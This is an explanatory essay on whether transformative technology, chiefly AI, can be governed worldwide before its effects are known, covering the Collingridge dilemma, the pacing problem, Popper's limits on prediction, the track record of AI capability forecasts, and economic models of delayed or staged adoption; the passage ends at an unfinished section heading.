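# Can Transformative Technology Be Governed Worldwide Before Its Effects Are Known?

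## What is the argument that technology cannot be governed in advance?

A transformative technology is one whose spread greatly changes an economy, the balance of power or the risks to civilisation. Railways and nuclear weapons are past examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current one. Global governance means the rules and institutions that bind or guide conduct in nearly all states, from treaties to a possible world authority. States have made dozens of agreements to limit weapons and the technologies behind them, and since 2023 they have held summits on AI.

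People have long disputed whether such governance can work for a technology that is still new. Sceptics argue that the rules would have to be written before anyone knows what they are for. In his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas rejects what he calls "epistemic and political pessimism", the assumption that AI's future is too speculative or too inevitable for decisions made today to matter. Chesterman (2026), reviewing the book in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, sympathises but objects that showing why the world needs such governance does not explain why those with power would create it.

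The sceptical argument has six steps:

1. A rule prevents a harm only if it is in force before the harm becomes irreversible.
2. Nobody knows the effects of a truly new technology until people use it widely.
3. So rules written in advance will miss the harms that matter.
4. The fallback, stopping new ideas before anyone tries them, needs near-total control worldwide.
5. Such control either fails under counter-pressure (the evasion, rivalry, backlash or radicalisation that a control itself produces) or becomes permanent and dangerous.
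6. So global governance of transformative technology is not feasible.

Steps 3 and 6 depend on unstated assumptions. Step 3 follows from the first two only if a rule must target a particular harm its drafters already have in mind. Supporters of adaptive regulation, which includes a planned procedure for revising rules as evidence arrives, deny this. Step 6 follows only if advance rules and pre-emptive control are the only ways to govern. The word "irreversible" in premise 1 also matters a good deal, because a late rule can still get a polluted river cleaned up, but extinction is permanent.

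The fallback in premise 4 has a serious literature behind it, though it may look like a straw man. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some level of technology will very probably devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The timing problem in the first three premises is older and goes back to a 1980 book.

### The Collingridge dilemma

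In *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, people need the information to know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and the power to change it so as to avoid them.

Collingridge argued that people seldom understand a technology's social effects while it is still easy to change. Early on, nobody knows enough about those effects to justify changing the technology, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control, and most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

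His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or how cars would rearrange social life. That July, according to Hansard (1908), one member of the House of Commons asked the government to warn manufacturers that it would stop registering cars able to exceed twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, suggested keeping any vehicle capable of more than fifteen off the public roads, because fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the road surface. John Burns, replying for the government, agreed that high speed was a factor in both. A law based on these concerns would have addressed dust and road damage rather than the harms that emerged later. Today those harms are well known, but changing the car means changing roads, suburbs, fuel supply and the jobs of millions of people.

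Collingridge argued that a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become clearer because of entrenchment: other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political mechanism, arguing that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. The people who benefit therefore have a reason to organise in the technology's defence well before the people it harms know they are being harmed.

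Collingridge's dilemma is loosely defined. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions in it, about time, knowledge and who holds the power to act, and they note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late". His wording is also milder than that of the six-step argument, since he wrote that late control is costly and slow, whereas premise 1 concerns harms that no later rule can undo. Someone could accept the dilemma for cars and still doubt that it supports premise 1 for any particular technology.

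### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not offer the dilemma as proof that control is impossible, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in a discussion of AI law in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. The rest of his work is mostly about how to respond to the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with that work.

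Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not help, because a decision-maker facing a new technology cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He asked instead how people could keep the power to control a technology, and he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can also repair quickly and cheaply. He treated this advice as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

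Electricity supply is an example. A planner can build a few very large power stations or many small units. The large stations may produce cheaper power, but they take a long time to build, tie up a great deal of capital and rely on specialised infrastructure. If the demand forecast is wrong, most of that money is lost, whereas a planner building small units can stop after the tenth. Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners assume high growth in demand, just in case, and build to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which makes the forecast look correct, so nobody notices or corrects the error.

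Corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge accepted, because monitoring has to be paid for and small units give up economies of scale. Croy adds that a developer has to decide how much to spend on corrigibility, and that this depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know at the start. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it either. Liebert and Schmidt worry that a society that took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether.

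Later writers have been less willing to give up on foresight. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists two ways out of the dilemma: regulation agile enough to follow the evidence, and an early attempt to predict the different futures a technology might bring. Collingridge would have supported only agile regulation. But his remedy assumes that someone will still be able to correct the first mistake, which is why the six-step argument focuses on irreversible harm.

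### The pacing problem

Lawyers have also raised the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, it can arise even when everyone understands the technology's effects, simply because the legislature is slow.

The phrase became current through a 2011 volume of essays. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technologies are developing ever faster while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down, as legislation stalls, regulation becomes rigid and courts take years. As a result, he says, obsolete frameworks still govern some problems, while others get no meaningful oversight. His examples include American air-quality law, in which Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard without allowing for changes to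 it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. The introduction to the volume, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, describes privacy rules with a similar flaw, in that they are based on a technology as it was at one moment and no longer fit once it changes.

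Governments also tend to know less than the firms they regulate. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) points out that private companies now develop most digital technology, and that officials often lack the expertise or access needed to assess it. Companies may therefore have the relevant knowledge early on without it reaching anyone who could write rules. With generative AI, both problems have arisen at once. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that deployment outpaced policy, and that many of the risks became apparent only after the systems were in wide use.

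International rules have usually been slower still. In *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, Kühn (2019) notes that states took almost 25 years to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the main arrangement for controlling missile technology came nearly 50 years after the first long-range rockets. Kühn is still fairly hopeful, because the lag is nothing new and talks on autonomous weapons have at least begun before those weapons have become a regular feature of world politics.

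A law can also change after it passes. In the autumn of 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the European Union's AI Act before the Act had come fully into force. Many observers saw American pressure behind the decision. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) nevertheless argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that revision is a normal part of regulating anything that keeps changing, and they call it a fallacy that lawmakers get only one chance. They concede that institutions usually prefer stability and that hard-won rules tend to stay unchanged.

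### Why the question is global

A government can enforce a ban on a technology only against people within its reach. That is enough when the harm is local. A city that bans cars, for example, gets cleaner streets whatever other cities do. But if the harm can spread across borders, as a virus or a piece of software can, a country with a ban is still exposed to whatever people build elsewhere.

Companies can also move their work to more permissive jurisdictions, as Chesterman describes. A regulator that acts too fast may drive innovation abroad, while one that acts too slowly exposes citizens to the risk. His example of acting too fast is the 2001 American moratorium on stem-cell research, after which the United States fell behind in the field. His example of acting too slowly is two decades of inaction on social media. Rivalry between states makes restraint harder still, because a country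 that holds back alone bears the whole burden and may give a competitor the advantage. Collingridge had already listed competition between firms, nations or regional blocs among the things that make a technology hard to redirect.

How many states must take part depends on how many could build the technology. An agreement among three states may be enough if only those three can afford to build it, but if any competent laboratory can, nearly every state has to join, and a single holdout can undo the work of the rest. Premise 4 assumes something close to the laboratory case. AI governance is far from that level of participation. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only seven states, the rich democracies of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while about a hundred had joined none.

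### Four senses of "feasible"

The conclusion depends on what "feasible" means, and people who disagree about it often use the word differently. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) starts from the rough definition that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. For global governance, it helps to split this definition into four questions.

| Sense | Question | Where the argument bears on it |
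|---|---|---|
| Technically possible | Do the knowledge and the tools exist? | Premises 1 to 3, on writing the right rule in time; premise 4, on detecting forbidden work |
| Politically attainable | Would enough governments adopt it, and soon enough? | Premise 1, because of the pacing problem; premise 4, because control must reach nearly every state |
| Stable over time | Would it go on working once in place? | Premise 5, where control fails under counter-pressure |
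| Acceptable in its costs | Is it worth what it takes in money, freedom and lost benefits? | Premise 5, where control becomes permanent and dangerous |

The division borrows from two schemes. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright asked whether any proposed institution was desirable, viable and achievable. In Wright (2006), *Compass Points*, an institution is viable if it would keep producing the results that motivated it. His example of failure is central economic planning, which governments put into practice but whose side effects defeated its aims. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, separates limits set by resources and technology from limits set by values, human motivation and institutions. Hamlin also notes that technical limits change as knowledge grows. For example, space flight was not yet possible in the early twentieth century, though no law of physics forbade it.

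Making governance more stable can make it less acceptable. A world authority that nobody could ever remove would be perfectly stable, but many people would reject it for that reason alone. Premise 5 therefore describes two different failures, instability and unacceptability, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Political attainability is the hardest of the four to assess. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish what is ruled out from what is more or less likely to succeed, and they judge that likelihood assuming the people concerned try. On that test, governments' unwillingness does not by itself make a treaty infeasible, any more than a person's reluctance to exercise makes exercise impossible, though this is little help to a diplomat. Wright adds that social limits, unlike physical ones, depend partly on what people believe them to be. If every government believes the others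 will never sign, none will put much effort into a draft.

Hamlin's most useful idea here is co-feasibility. Several things may each be possible alone but impossible together. A loose declaration on a dangerous technology may be inexpensive and easy to sign but do nothing to stop a determined builder. Inspectors in every laboratory might stop the builder, but few states would admit them. To establish step 6, a sceptic has to show that no single arrangement passes all four tests, and a defender of global governance has to produce one that does.

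## How much can be known about a technology before it is used?

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that nobody knows the effects of a truly new technology until people use it widely. Collingridge supported that view with cases such as the car. The philosopher Karl Popper had already gone further in his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, arguing that some kinds of foresight are logically impossible.

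### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict human development from laws or patterns in history. Marx's was the best known. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
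3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it depends on having one.

McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus used the best science of his day, but he could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

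Popper's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that future knowledge is unpredictable. He reasoned informally that anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He also claimed to have a formal proof, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. It would follow that no society can predict its own future states of knowledge.

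If Popper is right, premise 2 gains some support, because a technology's effects depend partly on later inventions. For example, engineers began adding lead to petrol only in the 1920s, so a member of parliament worrying about cars in 1908 could not have foreseen lead pollution without first foreseeing the additive.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later but lack now. This definition trivially implies that nobody has such knowledge now, but not that any is coming. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they cannot know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The professor is correct, but has not shown that the exam contains any such questions.

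The same essay accepts that unforeseen discoveries will very probably shape the future, as they have shaped the past. That may be enough for a sceptic about governance. But this claim is an empirical generalisation rather than a logical barrier, so it makes sense to ask how much people can foresee, about which technologies and how far ahead.

### How much a rule needs to know

People can know that something will be possible without knowing how to do it. Mises Wire notes that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century, although they had no idea how to build a set. Popper's argument does not apply to such forecasts because it concerns predicting the content of a discovery.

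Popper's defenders are right that an unforeseen discovery could overturn any particular forecast, as happened to Malthus's. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make a forecast worthless. Popper himself claimed less than his admirers sometimes do. In a passage from the preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says that he has ruled out predicting historical developments only so far as they are "influenced by the growth of our knowledge", and that social theories can still predict what will happen under given conditions.

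Popper drew a distinction that matters for regulation, between conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") and unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because they combine conditional predictions with the current positions of the sun, earth and moon, and because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so long-range prophecies about it fail, though conditional predictions may still be sound.

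A rule can often rest on a conditional prediction. If a virus spreads through the air and kills a third of the people it infects, releasing it would be a catastrophe, regardless of who made it or how. A government can act on that prediction without forecasting when someone will make such a virus, but someone must first have thought of the condition. Nobody in 1908 could have predicted that if refiners put lead in petrol, children would breathe it.

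For effects that nobody has thought of in advance, Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning reforms aimed at one specific goal at a time, so that people can spot unintended effects and correct them. Collingridge similarly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Both approaches are weak where the first mistake is irreversible.

### Capabilities, uses and effects

People can try to forecast what a technology will be able to do, how people will use it, or how those uses will affect society. Premise 2 is only about effects, but forecasters have had very different kinds of difficulty with each of the three.

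Two physicists made opposite predictions about nuclear energy in the same month, and the optimistic one was right. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom as "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by the remark, realised that a chain reaction could release the energy if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He did not know which element would do it, and nobody discovered uranium fission until the end of 1938. But his idea was definite enough to act on, and in 1936 he assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

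A correct forecast helps a government only if the government can tell it apart from the incorrect ones. An official who consulted both Szilard and Rutherford in 1933 would have had good reason to believe Rutherford, even though Szilard turned out to be right.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which described nuclear warfare, also inspired Szilard. Wells foresaw this use of nuclear energy three decades before it happened, and his forecast helped, in a small way, to bring it about.

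Forecasts of cheap, widespread nuclear power have not come true, although they were right that reactors would work. Ćirković blames what he considers unwise political and cultural decisions in the 1970s and 1980s, and says such forecasts are not comparable to those that get the science wrong. Others would dispute his judgment of those decisions. Whether or not they were unwise, the use of nuclear power depended on choices by voters, utilities and governments, which physics could not have predicted.

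The most striking successful prediction of a technology's effects is the Franck report of June 1945, in which seven scientists on the American bomb project warned that using the weapon without notice would start a nuclear arms race and that the American lead would last only a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report came about five weeks before the first atomic explosion, so it is a direct counterexample to premise 2 if the premise applies to every effect. But the scientists had two advantages that a regulator will often lack, since they already knew what the weapon would do and rivalry between great powers was a familiar pattern.

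Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are an example of both failure and partial success in predicting a technology's effects. Around 1930, their inventors set out to find a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. They succeeded, but did not consider how the gases might affect the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would break down the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 states agreed on a treaty to limit the gases.

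Molina and Rowland's warning came more than forty years after CFCs were introduced, so it does not show that anyone could have foreseen the harm at the start. But they were able to give it before anyone had clearly measured the damage, because they worked from laboratory chemistry and the quantity of gas that industry was releasing. They got an important detail wrong, since they expected the ozone layer to thin gradually worldwide and instead a hole formed over Antarctica. The warning was still useful because cutting emissions was the right response to either problem.

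Forecasts of harm are hard to score, because a warning that people heed can prevent the harm. Counting only the predicted disasters that happened would therefore underrate the people who gave the best warnings. McDonough describes a similar effect with Marx, whose account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists the chance to study them and change their practices to avoid a revolution.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

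We can learn little from famous cases about how often forecasters are right, because people remember the striking ones. Comparing forecasts with measured results is more informative, and several writers have recently done this for AI. Most of their comparisons cover only a year or two and concern AI's capabilities far more than its effects.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that logs the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of its twelve forecasts had come due. One was correct, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including claims that it would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are far too few to give a hit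 rate.

Most other forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

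That result should worry anyone who plans to rely on independent forecasters, because the people with the least commercial interest in AI had the least accurate expectations, while those with the most to gain from exaggeration came closest. But the result covers one technology over a short period of unusually fast progress, and the ranking might well reverse in a slowdown.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes AI progress month by month, can be tested more precisely because it contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the figure to 75 per cent, and by July 2026 newer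 data had moved their preliminary estimate to about 75 per cent as well.

In November the same forecasters found that their forecast had been too slow on the point they cared about most. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this "very unexpected" and calculated that it put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had until then given even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

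A well-informed group that publishes its errors changed its central date by a year or more within a few months. That is not bad for a technology forecast, and the group had been right about the direction throughout. It is still a problem for a treaty that may take decades to negotiate, because drafters who need a date will not get a reliable one.

AI may make forecasting cheaper. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs seasonal contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. A regulator could soon put thousands of questions to such systems for little money. But a contest contains only questions that somebody has thought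 to ask, so its results do not answer Collingridge's objection to forecasting.

### What the trends in AI can predict

A forecaster can also measure a trend and extend it. The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR (2026) has warned that the horizon is not how long a model can work by itself, since models are usually much faster than people.

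The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when METR's long-run trend was a doubling every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026 and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given about seven hours by then. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but the projection fell well short of the reported figure.

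A forecast based only on the more recent data would have been more accurate. METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 in January 2026, after a change in the tasks. The November figure is equivalent to a doubling time of roughly 110 days, so the faster trend has held up fairly well. But in 2025 it was hard to know which trend to extend, because there were only a handful of recent models to judge from.

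The growth rate of AI models' time horizons is also more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long people take were systematically off. METR's own estimates also have wide margins. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under two hours to more than 20.

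Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that took effect at a particular horizon would have to allow for all this.

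The trend also does not cover every kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder for a computer to check a choice of research direction.

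The gap between tests and actual use is wider still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers and leave out the mess of real work. His comparison depends on converting one measure into another and includes little about Anthropic, which has released less data. Even if his figures are several times too high, a regulator who used test results to estimate when workplaces would use AI would get the date badly wrong.

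A second trend concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts unseen text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures, which companies normally keep private, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

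Popper warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Here the conditions evidently changed, though people disagree about how. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly fits what was already public: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate reflects catching up and may not continue. The data are also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code.

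Capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. For now, whether AI progress changed pace in early 2026 depends partly on which measure is used.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but says it does not reflect the later training in which models learn to write code or solve science problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them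 came from something other than lower loss. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer may therefore have good reason to expect its next model to be stronger without knowing whether that model will be able to design a virus.

### Mapping the tech tree

Ćirković thinks people could do much better than extend trends. He is responding to Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Ćirković objects that this comparison makes technological development look almost random. He proposes mapping possible technologies to show which ones lead to which, like the tech tree in a strategy game. Analysts could then mark the branches that threaten civilisation, and governments could steer research away from them or at least prepare.

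Ćirković mainly argues that technology, unlike abstract science or art, always develops through steps that people can explain in terms of existing or neighbouring technologies. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car. The mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which tend to fail, so he can find a fault that baffles the owner without knowing every part in detail. For technologies that do not exist yet, Ćirković points to exploratory engineering, which studies what known physics allows and what human scientists could plausibly achieve. He also lists practical tools, including patent analysis, expert surveys and methods for ranking technologies when the criteria are vague or in conflict.

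The mechanic's car, however, is a finished object that other people designed and documented, whereas the dangerous technologies on a map would be ones that nobody has built. Ćirković anticipates a similar objection, that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. If no one has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably weak and indirect, so the map is likely to have the least detail about the technologies that matter most. The worst dangers may also come from effects on society rather than from a single destructive device. His example is a technology that distorts public discussion worldwide, like a much more powerful version of deepfakes. Modelling those effects could require more resources than are available for a long time.

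Ćirković replies that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. The philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković admits that such cases do not prove a map is feasible, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on those who say it is not. He adds that the map could include probabilities, and that even a perfect map would only show where it is safe to go, not make anybody go there.

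His examples are also evidence against his view. Wright and von Neumann pioneered the technologies they misjudged. A mapmaker would consult experts like them, so a map compiled from expert opinion would have contained the same mistakes. Exploratory engineering is less exposed to this problem because it relies more on physical limits than on anyone's sense of what is likely. But it can only show what is possible, and a list of everything that physics permits would be too long to guide a research policy.

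A partial map still seems achievable and worth having. It would be most reliable for capabilities that are one or two steps, mostly engineering, from existing work. It would be least reliable for social effects, which Ćirković barely discusses in his reply. It would also have to record disagreement among experts, since a map based on Rutherford's views in 1933 would have marked nuclear power as a dead end.

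## What should a regulator do when the harms are unknown?

Forecasts of new technologies are patchy, so governments usually have to act before they know whether a technology is dangerous. They can allow it, hold it back until they know more, or try it on a small scale. Economists have built several models of this choice, most of them since 2023 and with AI in mind. The models differ on whether to slow down, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

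### Option value

Suppose a new technology is worth 100 to society if it is benign and minus 600 if it is harmful. It has a 90 per cent chance of being benign, and nobody can undo its adoption. Gains and losses next year count for 95 per cent as much as they would today.

Adopting the technology everywhere now is worth 30 on average, so a government that had to choose between now and never should adopt it. But if the government can wait a year to learn whether the technology is benign, and adopt it only if it is, the average value rises to 85.5. The difference of 55.5 is the option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more information arrives.

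| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 | 30 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 | 85.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.95 × 30 | 28.5 |
| Try it on 5% of the economy, with harm in proportion | 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 95 | 82.7 |
| Try it on 5% of the economy, with the full harm possible | 0.9 × (5 + 0.95 × 95) − 0.1 × 600 | 25.7 |

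In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that, in environmental decisions, keeping the ability to act differently later has a value that a one-off calculation of expected gains leaves out (*Metis AI*, 2026). Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, because both mean giving up the right to choose later.

Waiting has no such value if the government learns nothing from it. The government then makes the same gamble a year late and is 1.5 worse off for the delay. If people can learn about the technology only by using it, a small trial is much better than either waiting or adopting it everywhere, provided that the trial can do only a little harm. A bank that tests a new lending program on 5 per cent of its customers risks roughly 5 per cent of what a full launch could cost it. But a laboratory that releases a contagious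 virus in one small town puts far more people at risk than those who live there, because the virus can spread.

A trial that can cause the full harm is the worst choice in the table. It carries the whole risk but brings only a twentieth of the first year's benefits, so even immediate adoption everywhere is better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier work with a similar warning that a first step creates an option only if its possible losses are limited and it leaves a real decision to make afterwards.

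In the example, so little is lost by waiting that a year of research would be worthwhile even if it had only a 3 per cent chance of exposing a harmful technology. The government should be willing to wait up to 21 years for a definite answer. The acceptable wait would be shorter for a medicine that could save lives in the meantime.

Option value can also be a reason to regulate early. With climate change, the irreversible act is emitting greenhouse gases, so the risk grows while a government waits for better evidence. According to a 2026 textbook, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close.

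The government in the example can already describe the harm, estimate its size and give it a probability, which Collingridge thought impossible for a new technology. Most of the models below also assume this knowledge, so they apply to harms that people have thought of but not confirmed.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at an unknown time, and some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

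A sector should switch to the technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds μ × λ × η × L. Here, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is dangerous, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the present value of everything the sector would then lose. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should switch as time passes.

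Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20 per cent initial chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the expected wait for the disaster is 20 years, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60.

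Learning in this model is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous has fallen only from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. The formula implies that no sector should use the slower-improving technology for roughly the first 18 years. Adoption of the faster-improving technology should start earlier, after about nine years, but then spread more gradually. After 30 years it should have reached about 14 per cent of sectors, compared with 29 per cent for the slower-improving one.

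Faster improvement in a technology calls for more caution for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and most of its benefits lie in the future, so a delay at the start gives up little of the total. The second reason is less convincing for people alive now, who would lose benefits to the delay and might not live to see the later ones.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know the likely damage in each. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting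 low-risk sectors use it freely and keeping it out of high-risk ones until a set date, a policy they call a regulatory sandbox.

All this depends on society learning about the danger at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might in practice either increase the risk or speed up learning.

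### When people learn only through use

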